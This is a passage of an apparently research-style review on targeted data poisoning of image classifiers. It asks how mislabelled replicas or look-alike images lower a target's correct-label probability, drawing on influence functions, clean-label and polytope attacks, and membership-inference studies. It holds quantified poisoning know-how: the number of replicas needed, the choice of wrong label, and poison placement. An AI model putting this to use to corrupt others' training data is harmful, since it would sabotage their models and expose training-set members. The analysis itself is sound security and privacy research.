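For logistic regression with two categories, the formula contains 1 minus the probability of A's recorded label, so A has more effect when the model gives that label a low probability. Relabelling an image already in the training set differs slightly from adding a mislabelled one, because it removes a clean contribution proportional to 1 − p as well as adding an opposite one proportional to p, where p is the probability of the image's true label. These two factors sum to 1, so to first order the effect does not depend on p.

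Koh and Liang tested the estimates for logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits by removing the 500 most influential training examples one at a time and retraining after each removal. The actual changes in test loss closely matched the predicted ones. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

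They also used influence functions to choose small alterations to training images. The task was to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. The network was Inception v3, already trained, with every layer frozen except the last. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these, Koh and Liang looked for training images whose alteration would flip the prediction after retraining. The alterations were too small to change the image's stored pixel values, and the labels stayed the same:

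| Training images altered, out of 1,800 | Correct predictions flipped, out of 591 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | All but one |

These clean-label attacks alter images but leave their labels unchanged, so the figures don't measure the effect of wrong labels, though they show that altering one training example in 1,800 can change a prediction when the gradients align. The most effective images to alter were ambiguous or already mislabelled, and the model had a high loss on them, as the formula implies. But freezing the earlier layers reduces the problem to logistic regression on fixed features, where influence functions work best. Koh and Liang also expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

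Later work found the estimates much less reliable for deep networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes two main sources of error, which are the derivation's assumptions that training has fully converged and that retraining starts from the final weights instead of new random ones. Koh and Liang's test on a convolutional network also restarted from the existing weights, so the correlation of 0.86 does not show how well the method predicts a fresh training run. Basu and colleagues, whose results *IMU* (2025) summarises, found that accuracy varied with a network's depth, width and regularisation. They concluded that the estimates are often brittle, though others have since defended their use.

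The formula is also less reliable for groups of examples, because it adds up their individual effects. It predicts that 50 mislabelled copies raise the target's loss 50 times as much as one copy. But as the network learns the wrong label, each further copy has a smaller error and changes the log-odds less. An influence function may therefore help to rank training images by their effect on a target, but it is a poor way to forecast how far a large poison set will lower the correct label's probability.

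### Why a mislabelled copy of the target is the most direct poison

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) studies clean-label poisons, but its argument starts from the mislabelled case. The attacker wants a low loss on the target image paired with a chosen wrong label. Adding the target to the training set with that label makes this loss part of what the network minimises. Every step on the mislabelled copy then follows the gradient the attacker wants, whatever the current weights are.

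An attacker who cannot insert the mislabelled target can try to imitate its gradient with other images. Geiping and colleagues measure the imitation by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A mislabelled copy of the target scores 1 in any network at any point in training. Another image can have a higher tangent-kernel similarity to the target than the copy does only if its gradients are longer.

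They also prove that if the full training gradient, which combines clean and poison samples, has a positive cosine similarity to the attacker's gradient, a small enough step lowers the attacker's loss. If the similarity stays above some positive value for the rest of training, and the steps stay small enough, the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero. This doesn't guarantee a low attacker's loss, since a gradient can vanish where the loss is still high. Even if a copy's gradient is perfectly aligned with the attacker's, the full gradient may not be, because clean images may outweigh the copy. In a clean 18-layer network, the similarity was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training was by then working against the wrong label. The similarity stayed positive in the poisoned network.

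Their experiments also suggest that similarity in gradients matters more than similarity in internal features. They altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, leaving the labels correct, and trained eight new networks from scratch for each of ten target cases. Matching gradients across all layers changed the 18-layer network's prediction to the intended label in 90% of trials, while two methods that matched only internal features succeeded in 3.75% and 1.25%. In a six-layer network, with larger alterations allowed, the gap was narrower: 86% against 79% and 53%. A deep network's features keep changing as it trains from scratch, so different images with similar features in one trained network may not affect each other much in the next, whereas an exact copy has the same features as the original in every network.

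### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

Networks usually learn what most similar images have in common before they memorise exceptions. Ren and colleagues explain this with the one-step formula. In each pass through the data, a cat mislabelled as a dog contributes one step towards "dog", while many correctly labelled cats contribute steps towards "cat". Early on, the errors on all these images are large, so the correctly labelled cats together have more effect. Their errors shrink as the network learns them, but the error on the mislabelled cat is still near 1, so its own steps begin to outweigh theirs. The network's prediction for the mislabelled cat moves first towards "cat" and then towards "dog", a path that Ren and colleagues call a zig-zag.

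Researchers who trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 found that its predictions for a difficult image changed so much from batch to batch that they showed no clear pattern without smoothing. They recommend averaging the predictions over time. The same instability affects any measurement of a single target image, because stopping training a few batches earlier or later could give quite a different probability.

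Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the timing on MNIST. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, after replacing some of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. Each row is an average over ten runs:

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch at which half are given the wrong label | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
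|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 18 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 20 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 21 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 23 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Test accuracy was highest between epochs 3 and 6, before the network had learned many of the wrong labels, so stopping training early can counter their effect. Even with 80% wrong labels, the network briefly reached 86% accuracy, because the errors were spread over nine categories and the correct label was still the most common one for each class. By the end of training, the network had learned at least 96% of the wrong labels in every row.

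*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple convolutional network goes through the same two stages when trained on artificial images. Each image has one patch with a signal that indicates its true class and one patch of random noise. In the first stage, the network relies mainly on the signal and assigns every image, including the mislabelled ones, to its true class. In the second stage, it fits some of the wrong labels by using the noise patches, which identify individual images.

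This order can reverse when a network uses the whole training set for every step. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that accuracy on the wrong labels then rose before accuracy on the clean ones, both in arithmetic tasks and on MNIST. The proposed explanation is that each wrong label can produce a larger gradient than each clean one. The difference in speed was greater when fewer labels were wrong, as is usual in targeted poisoning. Image classifiers normally train on small batches, as in the experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes, so the usual order is still more likely to apply to them.

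Late memorisation also limits what the tangent kernel can predict. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier result that a network's weights must move far from their starting values to fit wrong labels. A similarity calculated at the start of training may therefore be very inaccurate by the time the network learns the poison samples.

### How far does a memorised wrong label reach?

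In principle, a network can learn a wrong label for one image without making the same mistake on others. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that all models that fit every training label store the same amount of information about label errors. The models differ in how much of that information affects their predictions on new inputs.

Nikolaou illustrates this with 4,096 training examples in which one feature determines the true label, 16 others are irrelevant, and about 15% of the labels are wrong. All the models in the comparison, none of which is a neural network, fitted practically every training label. A random forest's error rate on new examples was 0.5 percentage points above the lowest possible. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example was 12.5 points above it. A model that Nikolaou built for the purpose, which memorised each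 training label but used a majority vote for any new input, was only 0.1 points above it.

*Deep lifts* (2026) constructs a neural network with a similar property. The network corrects its output at each mislabelled point with a narrow bump that is exactly zero outside a small interval around that point. Wrong labels can therefore do almost no harm to predictions on new inputs, but ordinary training on photographs may not find such a network.

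The MNIST results suggest that a wrong label often affects the output on other images. Baygorrea and Gomes's network finished with a test accuracy of 98.5% when trained without wrong labels, and 13 points lower when 20% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy would have fallen by almost nothing if the network had memorised the wrong labels purely locally, and by about 20 points if it had copied the nearest training image's label. The actual drop was closer to the second figure, which agrees with Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that overfitted networks reproduce the label frequencies in their training data. But the errors were scattered over the whole training set, so the experiment cannot measure how far the effect of one wrong label extends.

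Almost all proofs that neural networks can memorise wrong labels harmlessly require inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples, according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026). CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, because each image has 3,072 dimensions and there are 50,000 training images.

Some evidence from a larger network suggests that it handles memorised images differently from the rest. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) compares images by how their losses vary together when the weights change slightly. In a network trained on ImageNet with 1,000 mislabelled images, those images formed a separate cluster, and their losses had an average variance of 2.138, compared with 1.112 for normal images. Predictions that depend on wrong labels therefore seem more sensitive to the exact weights. The measurement does not show how much those labels changed the predictions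 for correctly labelled neighbours.

Han and colleagues' proof shows one way a memorised label can affect a new image. In their model, each test image combines a class signal with a noise patch taken from a training image, and new random noise of the same strength is added to the patch. The network makes mistakes because it has linked some of those patches to wrong labels. After training, its test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' mislabelling rates, so at least 10% if a fifth of each class has wrong labels. The proof depends on this reuse of training patches. It also requires the number of dimensions to grow at least with the square of the number of training images, so its figures do not carry over to CIFAR-10. If real networks memorise in a similar way, a wrong label should do most harm to images that share the mislabelled image's incidental details, such as its background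 or the animal's exact pose, and a replica of the target shares all of these details with the target.

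## How far does the probability fall when the target itself is in the training set with a wrong label?

In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a handful of mislabelled replicas can lower a target's correct-label probability from almost 100% to a few per cent. The most direct measurements come from privacy research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular image was in a model's training set, usually from how confidently the model classifies it. Mislabelled replicas make this easier because they lower the probability by different amounts in member models, which have trained on the correctly labelled original as well as the replicas, and in non-member models, which have trained on the replicas but not the original.

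### Sixteen replicas of a ship

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, picked 250 CIFAR-10 training images at random and chose a random wrong label for each. They inserted each image 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, with the same wrong label each time. They trained 128 Wide-ResNets, a type of deep convolutional network, for 100 epochs on random halves of the clean data, so each correctly labelled target was a member of the training set for half of the networks and a non-member for the other half. Sixteen replicas equal about 0.06% of the 25,000 clean images in each training set.

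They give exact figures for one target, a ship. The last column is a calculation from the balance formula in the previous section, not a measurement:

| Models | Probability of "ship", no replicas | Probability of "ship", 16 replicas | Balance formula, 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 99.99–100% | 0.4–28.5% | 5.9% |
| Non-member | 99.98–100% | 0–2.4% | 0% |

The log-odds fell by at least 12 in the non-member models and at least 10 in the member models. Every non-member prediction must have changed from "ship" to another class, since the probability of "ship" was below 10%. The member predictions almost certainly changed too, because the 16 replicas share one wrong label, which probably received most of the remaining probability.

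The balance formula gives 1/17, or about 6%, for the member models because they trained on one correct copy and 16 wrong ones. That is within the measured range, but this is a weak test because the odds of "ship" differed by a factor of about 100 between the lowest and highest member models, even though all of them had the same replicas and original. For one, two, four and eight replicas, the formula gives 50%, 33%, 20% and 11%. The distributions that Tramèr and colleagues plot for five images also move lower with more replicas.

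The formula gives 0% for non-member models because it leaves out the roughly 2,500 other ships in the training set. Suppose that together they support the correct label as much as s correctly labelled copies of the target would. The non-member probability is then s/(s+16). A maximum of 2.4% means that s is below 0.4, so under this assumption the other ships combined had less effect than half a correctly labelled copy of the target.

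One ship is a small sample, but indirect evidence suggests that many of the other targets behaved similarly. Without replicas, different images had probabilities on very different scales, so Tramèr and colleagues needed a separate cut-off for each image to tell members from non-members. With 16 replicas, roughly the same cut-off worked for all five plotted images. They then applied a single cut-off to all the targets, chosen to misclassify only one non-member in a thousand as a member. With it, they identified 0.1% of members without replicas, no better than guessing, and 43% with 16. The 16 replicas apparently influenced a target's probability more than the image's own peculiarities did.

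Tramèr and colleagues poisoned all 250 targets at once to save computing time, which could have exaggerated the fall. With 16 replicas of each target, the training set contained 4,000 mislabelled images, about 14% of the total, and test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. About 25 of the targets would have been ships, adding about 400 mislabelled ship pictures to the 2,500 clean ones. If these had affected all ship pictures equally, they would have lowered the probability of "ship" by about 14% of its value, far less than the measured fall. They also repeated the experiment with only 50 targets and got similar results.

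### Why the original makes such a difference

A correctly labelled original resists the replicas more strongly as they succeed, because its error grows while theirs shrink. With 16 replicas and one original, the errors in the two-category case change as follows:

| Current correct-label probability | Combined error of the 16 replicas | Error of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
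| 0.059 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In a non-member model, only other images counteract the fall in the target's probability. The network already classifies most of the other ships correctly, so their errors are small and stay small even when the target's probability falls sharply. This is why the probability falls faster and further in non-member models.

An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports this explanation. When they capped the loss of each training example, the replicas still pushed the probability very low, but the original no longer clearly separated the two kinds of model.

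Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-9, and eight replicas for each target. They measured margins instead of probabilities and again found a larger fall in non-member models. They focused on 24 targets whose membership was relatively easy to detect even without poisoning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the replicas raised the attack's score on these targets by 0.24 from 0.55. Test accuracy did not measurably change, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the result.

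Liu and colleagues then used up to 256 replicas per target. The average difference in margin between member and non-member models was 3.64 at about 32 replicas and 3.01 at 256. They call this decline suggestive rather than confirmed, partly because they chose the comparison after seeing the data. The balance formula predicts no decline. With k replicas, the odds of the correct label are (1+s)/k for a member and s/k for a non-member, so the original multiplies the odds by (1+s)/s for any k. If the margins approximate log-odds, differences of 3.0 to 3.6 correspond to an s of about 0.03 to 0.05. This is consistent with the limit of 0.4 for the ship and again means that the rest of the clean data protected a target very little compared with its own correctly labelled copy.

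### How many replicas bring the probability below 0.15?

The *Chameleon* attack uses only predicted labels, so it works best when non-member models misclassify the target and member models do not. Eight mislabelled replicas per target were too many, because both kinds of model often gave the wrong label. An existing label-based attack then identified no members at a cut-off that mistook 1% of non-members for members. At the same error rate, an attack that used the probabilities identified 91.4% of members. The correctly labelled original therefore still affected the probability in cases where it no longer kept the prediction correct.

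The researchers instead varied the number of replicas from target to target. They chose 500 training images at random from each dataset and trained 18-layer networks on random halves of the clean data. For each target they averaged the correct-label probability over eight non-member models. If the average was above 0.15, they added one replica and trained new networks, up to a limit of six rounds. The mean numbers of replicas per target were:

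| Dataset | Mean number of replicas |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 |
| GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) | 3.5 |

Each CIFAR-10 target needed at most four replicas, and each CIFAR-100 target at most two. The mislabelled images totalled about 700 for CIFAR-10, and test accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on each dataset.

These averages include targets that needed no replicas because their probability was already below 0.15. An average of 0.6 means that at least a third of the CIFAR-100 targets needed none, which is plausible because the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-100 classified only 67% of test images correctly. The CIFAR-100 average is therefore low largely because many targets started with a low probability, and it is not evidence that each replica has a greater effect there. The GTSRB average may be too low,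 because any target that reached the six-round limit would have needed more replicas than it received. Traffic-sign datasets also tend to contain several photographs of the same sign, which could explain why a few replicas had less effect.

Even with an average below 0.15, up to two of the eight networks could give the correct label a probability above one half. A later network trained with the same number of replicas might therefore still classify the target correctly.

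*Chameleon* also includes a simple theory of the predicted label. It assumes that training chooses a label for the target, and that each labelled copy which disagrees with the choice makes that choice less likely by a fixed factor. With k replicas, C categories and a constant τ that sets the size of this factor, the chance that a network labels the target correctly is

non-member: 1 / [e^(k/τ) + C − 1]

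member: e^(−k/τ) / [e^(−1/τ) + e^(−k/τ) + (C−2) e^(−(k+1)/τ)]

For ten categories and the study's value of τ = 0.5, this gives:

| Replicas | Non-member models that are correct | Member models that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 32% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.25% |

The difference between the two kinds of model is largest with one replica and almost disappears with four. Experiments that used the same number of replicas for every target had a similar pattern, in which the attack first improved and then got worse. But the theory leaves out all other training images, so it cannot explain why traffic signs needed more replicas than CIFAR-10 images. It also describes how often the label is right, which differs from the probability each network outputs.

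If the training set contains one mislabelled copy of an image and not the original, any network that fits all its training labels will give that image the wrong label. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) describes such a network, trained on CIFAR-10, which gave the wrong label to 100% of its mislabelled training images. A second network, trained on the first one's outputs but not on those images, gave the wrong label to only 5.28% of them. Its scores for the wrong labels were still high enough to reveal some of what the first network had memorised.

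### The choice of wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues compared four ways of labelling four replicas of each target, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Choosing one wrong label at random for all the replicas gave the best membership inference. Using the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest or lowest probability worked slightly less well. Giving each replica a different wrong label was much worse, and at low error rates it was worse than using no replicas.

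These results measure how well the attack separates members from non-members, not how far each type of label lowers the probability. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the failure of mixed labels to the network learning to spread its probability almost evenly over the categories, whether or not the original is present. With ten categories, an even spread would leave the correct label with about 10%. The probability would have fallen steeply in both kinds of model, so the attack could not easily tell them apart.

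For flipping a prediction, the most likely wrong label does seem to work better in some networks. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, relabelled 500 CIFAR-10 training images, leaving no correctly labelled originals, and counted how many the network then gave the new label. Their 18-layer networks had adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted images to make predictions harder to change. They tested the standard form and a variant called TRADES, which balances resistance to distortion against ordinary accuracy. The "runner-up" is the wrong label that a clean model scored highest:

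| Images relabelled | Standard, random label | Standard, runner-up | TRADES, random label | TRADES, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 3.0% | 13.4% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| Smallest margins | 10.4% | 78.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Margins easiest to reverse by a small distortion | 67.8% | 67.4% | 40.8% | 98.0% |

The runner-up label did better in five of the six comparisons, which agrees with the earlier argument that the label in second place has the smallest gap to close. The size of the advantage is much less certain, since it ranges from nothing to nearly 68 percentage points. Part of the advantage also does not come from relabelling. Jung and Szyller matched the images in the last row with similar ones whose labels they left alone, and the standard network still gave 23.8% of those the runner-up label.

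### Networks that learn fewer of the wrong labels

Repeated copies also had less effect in the adversarially trained networks than in the Wide-ResNets. In another experiment, Jung and Szyller varied how many times each relabelled image appeared in the training set, again without the correct original:

| Copies with the runner-up label | Images given that label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% |
| 1 | 25.0% |
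| 5 | 45.8% |
| 10 | 60.2% |

Even with ten mislabelled copies and no correctly labelled one, about 40% of the images did not get the wrong label. The share that did depends heavily on the set-up, since a single mislabelled copy was enough for 64–71% of similarly chosen images in Jung and Szyller's main experiment. The rise in this share with the number of copies is more informative, because the share stayed between 18.6% and 21.2% in a comparison group that the network never trained on. For their main experiments, Jung and Szyller kept the version of each network that did best on validation images rather than the final one, which may have favoured versions that had not yet memorised many wrong labels.

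They also tested ImageNet, using an 18-layer network with one wrong label per relabelled image. Depending on the defence, the network predicted the new label for only 2.0–14.7% of the relabelled images. This is some evidence that a wrong label has less effect in a large dataset, but it is weak evidence about ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because the defended networks classified only 25–55% of clean test images correctly and so had not learned many of the correct labels well either.

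The evidence on pretrained networks is mixed. *Chameleon* tested its attack on a fine-tuned VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights pretrained on ImageNet. The attack recognised 29.4% of members at a 1% error rate, compared with 22.8% for the 18-layer network trained from scratch. The paper suggests that larger networks memorise more easily. But VGG-16 also differs from the smaller network in design and pretraining, and a better membership score need not mean a larger fall in probability.

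By contrast, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that classifiers using features from self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels, gave only 1.3% of mislabelled training images their wrong label. Random guessing would have given 10%, so the classifiers were still mostly recognising the true categories. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) similarly reports that, with frozen features, relabelling images from one category had little effect until most of the category had the wrong label. When the features cannot change, a classifier is less able to treat one image as an exception, and its output for a mislabelled image depends more on the labels of other images with similar features.

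## How similar must the mislabelled images be to the target?

A mislabelled image can lower the target's correct-label probability without being an exact copy of the target. The effect shrinks as the network processes the two images less similarly, but most of the evidence on how quickly it shrinks is indirect, coming from privacy attacks, clean-label poisons and experiments that remove training images. Researchers also measure similarity in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

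### Four measures of similarity

| Measure | What it compares | Depends on the training image's label? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The colour values of the two images | No |
| Features | The outputs of the network's last hidden layer for the two images | No |
| Gradients | The weight changes that training on each image would cause | Yes |
| Measured effect | The target's score in networks trained with and without the other image | Yes |

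Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are to a classifier. Mirroring a photograph of a ship can change almost every pixel, but most image classifiers train on randomly mirrored pictures and so learn to give both versions similar outputs. Photographs of a ship and an airplane against the same blue background may be closer in pixel distance than two photographs of the same ship.

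Feature distance avoids some of these problems but can be too coarse. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found that ten directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the last-layer features of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so these features probably show an image's category much better than they show which cats look most alike. Features also differ from one trained network to the next.

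TracIn, a common gradient measure, takes the dot product of the two images' loss gradients at several saved checkpoints from training, then sums the results, weighting each by the learning rate at that checkpoint. This score combines the tangent kernel with the prediction errors on both images. Changing the training image's label can therefore reverse the score's sign, but it doesn't affect pixel or feature distances.

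The choice of wrong label matters too. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that the success of a clean-label attack on the same CIFAR-10 target varied significantly with the category of the poison samples. It proposes to explain this by "poisoning distance", the distance between a clean model's weights and those of the nearest model that gives the target the intended wrong label. This explanation suggests that two images equally similar to the target could have different effects if their wrong labels differ, although poisoning distance doesn't measure image similarity itself.

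### Measuring the effect directly

The most direct approach is to train many networks on different subsets of the data and see which training images affect the target. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 nine-layer networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded the margin of every test image in every network. For each target they then fitted a simple formula, which they call a datamodel:

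predicted margin = θ_0 + the sum of θ_j over all training images j in the subset

The weight θ_j estimates how much the target's margin changes when image j is in the training set. The fitting method sets a weight to zero unless the image clearly helps to predict the margin. On new random subsets, the formula's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of newly trained networks.

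The training images with the most positive and most negative weights usually looked like the target, with the positive ones in its category and the negative ones in other categories. If the target is a cat, for example, a training image of a dog in the same pose and colours may lower the target's margin. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of images, including those with the most negative weights, and retrained. The changes in margin predicted from the weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual changes, so the weights reflect real effects of the training images.

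Like mislabelled samples, these look-alikes are close to the target but have a different label. Nearly all of them are correctly labelled, though, and a cat mislabelled "dog" can look much more like the target than any real dog does. A deliberately mislabelled image could therefore have a larger effect than these weights suggest. The images with the largest effects tend to look similar to the target, but this does not mean that every similar image has a large effect.

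Ilyas and colleagues compared datamodels with the other measures by asking how many training images they had to remove before networks misclassified a target on average. When they chose the images by datamodel weight, removing 40 was enough for 20% of the test images. The best of the other measures required more than 600. For the same number of removed images, datamodel weights produced the largest fall in margin, followed by TracIn and then feature distance. Averaging the feature distances over as many as 1,000 networks made no noticeable difference, so random variation between networks does not explain why feature distance did worse. (Influence functions calculated from the last layer often failed to find images that looked similar at all.)

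That comparison involved removing correctly labelled images that support the target. Ilyas and colleagues needed far fewer images to flip a prediction when they relabelled the highest-weighted ones instead of removing them. They did not repeat the comparison between measures for relabelled images, so it is less certain that feature distance would be as poor a guide to which images to relabel.

Most of the training set seems to have little effect on any one target. When Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with a weight of zero (about 5% of the training set), the target's margin hardly changed. An unrelated image might still do some harm if it were mislabelled, and a similar image can have a weight of zero if others like it have the same effect. Even so, the result fits the earlier argument that 100 mislabelled images have little effect on a target if they are spread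 over the whole dataset.

### Similarity compared with the clean images nearby

How close a mislabelled image must be to the target also depends on how close the clean images are. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a classifier that takes a majority vote among the three nearest training images. An attacker adds two copies of the target, one labelled correctly and one wrongly, and a third image that has the same wrong label and is slightly different from the target but closer to it than any other training image. If the training set doesn't contain the correctly labelled original, the three added images vote two to one for the wrong label. If it does, the original replaces the third image among the nearest three, and the vote is two to one for the correct label. The third image is equally far from the target in both cases but affects the prediction only in the first.

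The measured effects of training images on neural networks also depend on the amount of other data, although networks do not take votes like this. Ilyas and colleagues fitted separate datamodels to networks trained on 10% and on 50% of CIFAR-10, and the images with the largest weights differed. In one case, the 10% datamodel identified a set of near-duplicates of the target that the 50% datamodel missed. This is probably because a random half of the data usually contains several of the near-duplicates, so adding one more changes little, whereas a random tenth may contain only one or none. Ilyas and colleagues suggest more generally that smaller subsets reveal the effects of larger groups of images.

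If so, a moderately similar mislabelled image should have more effect on a target with few similar clean images. Near-duplicates are common enough for this to matter. Nine annotators compared each CIFAR-10 test image with the training images that had the largest datamodel weights. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the annotators identified a training image as showing the same scene. Such a target already has at least one clean training image that is probably more similar to it than most mislabelled images would be.

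### Altered copies of the target

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether mislabelled copies work better if they differ slightly from the target. They used eight copies per target and compared four versions:

- exact copies
- copies with random noise
- copies with alterations such as rotations and shifts
- "unadversarial" copies, with small pixel changes that make trained networks as confident as possible of the true label

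The exact copies gave the best membership inference, and the unadversarial copies did much worse. This doesn't establish that altered copies lower the target's probability less. As with the mixed wrong labels in the previous section, a poor score could mean that the altered copies lowered the probability equally in member and non-member models, or that they had little effect on it in either. Tramèr and colleagues did not report the target's probability for the altered copies.

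Their main experiment is better evidence that small differences do not matter much. The networks trained with random flips and crops, so they rarely received a replica's exact pixels. If the crops shifted each image by up to four pixels in any direction, a common setting for CIFAR-10, each replica had 162 possible versions, counting mirror images. Sixteen replicas over 100 epochs would then have included the unaltered picture only about ten times out of 1,600. The probability of "ship" still fell to between 0 and 2.4% in the non-member models. Mislabelled images shifted by a few pixels or mirrored can therefore have a very large effect, at least in networks that train on clean images altered in the same way.

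### A different photograph of the same object

In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues used mislabelled images that differed more from the target, assuming that the attacker has only an image similar to it. To find pairs of similar images, they used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to calculate features for all of CIFAR-10's training images, then matched each image with its nearest neighbour. The pairs often showed the same object from another angle or at another scale.

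The attacker added four mislabelled copies of the target's neighbour and then tried to work out whether the target itself was in the training set. At a cut-off that mistook 0.1% of non-members for members, the attack identified more members when it used copies of the exact target, but less than 1.6 times as many.

The attacker measured the neighbour's probability, not the target's, so this result is not direct evidence that a mislabelled neighbour lowers the target's probability. The networks differed only in whether they had also trained on the correctly labelled target. The attack worked because adding that one correctly labelled image noticeably changed the neighbour's probability, much as adding a correctly labelled copy of the neighbour would have.

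An indirect argument about the target is still possible, because the similarity between two images in the one-step formula is the same in both directions. If training on the correctly labelled target raises the neighbour's correct-label score, training on the mislabelled neighbour should lower the target's. The size of the effect may differ, because it also depends on the prediction errors. The formula also describes a single small step, not a whole training run. The experiment used only the nearest neighbour of each image, so it does not show how the effect declines with distance.

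Images from outside the dataset seem less effective. In a separate experiment, Tramèr and colleagues let the attacker supply half of the training data and tried to make all the other images easier to identify as members. Mislabelled images from CIFAR-100 or MNIST, and images of random noise, did worse than mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. This experiment again measured membership inference, and a very large share of the data was poisoned, but the result agrees with the datamodel evidence that unrelated images have little effect.

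### Close and remote neighbours

*Chameleon* added two mislabelled replicas of a CIFAR-10 target to the training data and measured the correct-label log-odds of the target and two other images. The log-odds of a "close" neighbour shifted much as the target's did, in both member and non-member models, while those of a "remote" neighbour hardly changed. This is the clearest illustration of the effect fading with distance, though it covers only one target and two neighbours.

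The experiment measured how putting wrong labels on the target affected its neighbours, which is the reverse of the question here. The same symmetry argument suggests that mislabelled copies of the close neighbour would affect the target more than mislabelled copies of the remote one.

"Close" also has an unusual meaning in *Chameleon*. A neighbour is close if its log-odds have a similar distribution to the target's in networks trained without poison, both when the target is in the training set and when it is not. The researchers treat each distribution as a bell curve and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the two curves are equally wide, it is

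½ × (difference between the means / standard deviation)²

The usual limit of 0.75 therefore allows the means to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations.

This would be a poor general measure of similarity. If including a target in the training set barely changes the classifier's confidence on it, an unrelated ship with the same average confidence could count as close. The measure makes more sense in *Chameleon* because, for images, the candidates were randomly altered versions of the target, and the test selected those on which the classifier's confidence behaved most like its confidence on the original.

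Similarity to the target made some difference even among altered versions of one picture. The attack judged membership from the predicted labels of 64 such versions. When the researchers raised the limit on alterations from 0.25 to 1.75, the share of members the attack identified at a 1% error rate fell gradually from 23.5% to 17.3%, apparently because the less similar versions were less reliable substitutes for the target.

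### Why the closest poison is not always the best

Clean-label research suggests that poison images closer to the target don't always work better. In a feature collision attack, the attacker alters images until their features nearly match the target's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, instead altered several images so that their features surround the target's. They call this a convex polytope attack, after the shape whose corners are the poison samples.

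Poison samples placed around the target can work from farther away than a single one because a network's last layer is a linear classifier. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poison samples' features, its scores are the same weighted average of their scores. Suppose the target lies halfway between two poison samples, and the wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by 1 for the first and by 3 for the second. The wrong label's score then exceeds the correct label's by 2 for the target, however far apart the two samples are. With two categories, this gives the correct label a probability of 0.12 for the target. A single poison sample can fail even when it is very close to the target, because the boundary between the categories can still pass between them.

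Zhu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that gives the wrong label to all the poison samples will also give it to the target if and only if the target's features are a weighted average of the poison samples' features, with no negative weights.

They tested both methods by altering five ship images in a set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, then retraining only the last layer of a network, to make it classify a particular frog as a ship. Feature collision succeeded in at most half of the trials on each of eight types of network, while the polytope attack succeeded in about half or more on most of them. Part of the difference arises because the attacker did not have the exact network under attack. Altered images that closely matched the frog's features in the attacker's own networks may not have matched them closely in the network under attack.

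The proof concerns only features and recorded labels, so it also applies to mislabelled images. A mislabelled exact copy always meets the condition on its own. Several different mislabelled images could also meet it together, and could then have more effect than a single closer image. But last-layer features often have hundreds of dimensions, and a few ordinary photographs would rarely surround a target in all of them. Tramèr and colleagues tried noisy and rotated copies with this method in mind, but these did worse than exact copies at membership inference.

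Training the whole network is a harder test because the features change. In this setting, the polytope attack almost never succeeded when it matched only last-layer features. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network learned to tell the poison samples, which were altered ships, from the target frog because they all came from a different category. This explanation would apply less to mislabelled images. If the target is a frog and the poison samples are other frogs labelled "ship", general differences between frogs and ships don't help, and the network can separate the samples from the target only by learning details of the individual pictures.

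### Mirroring the target

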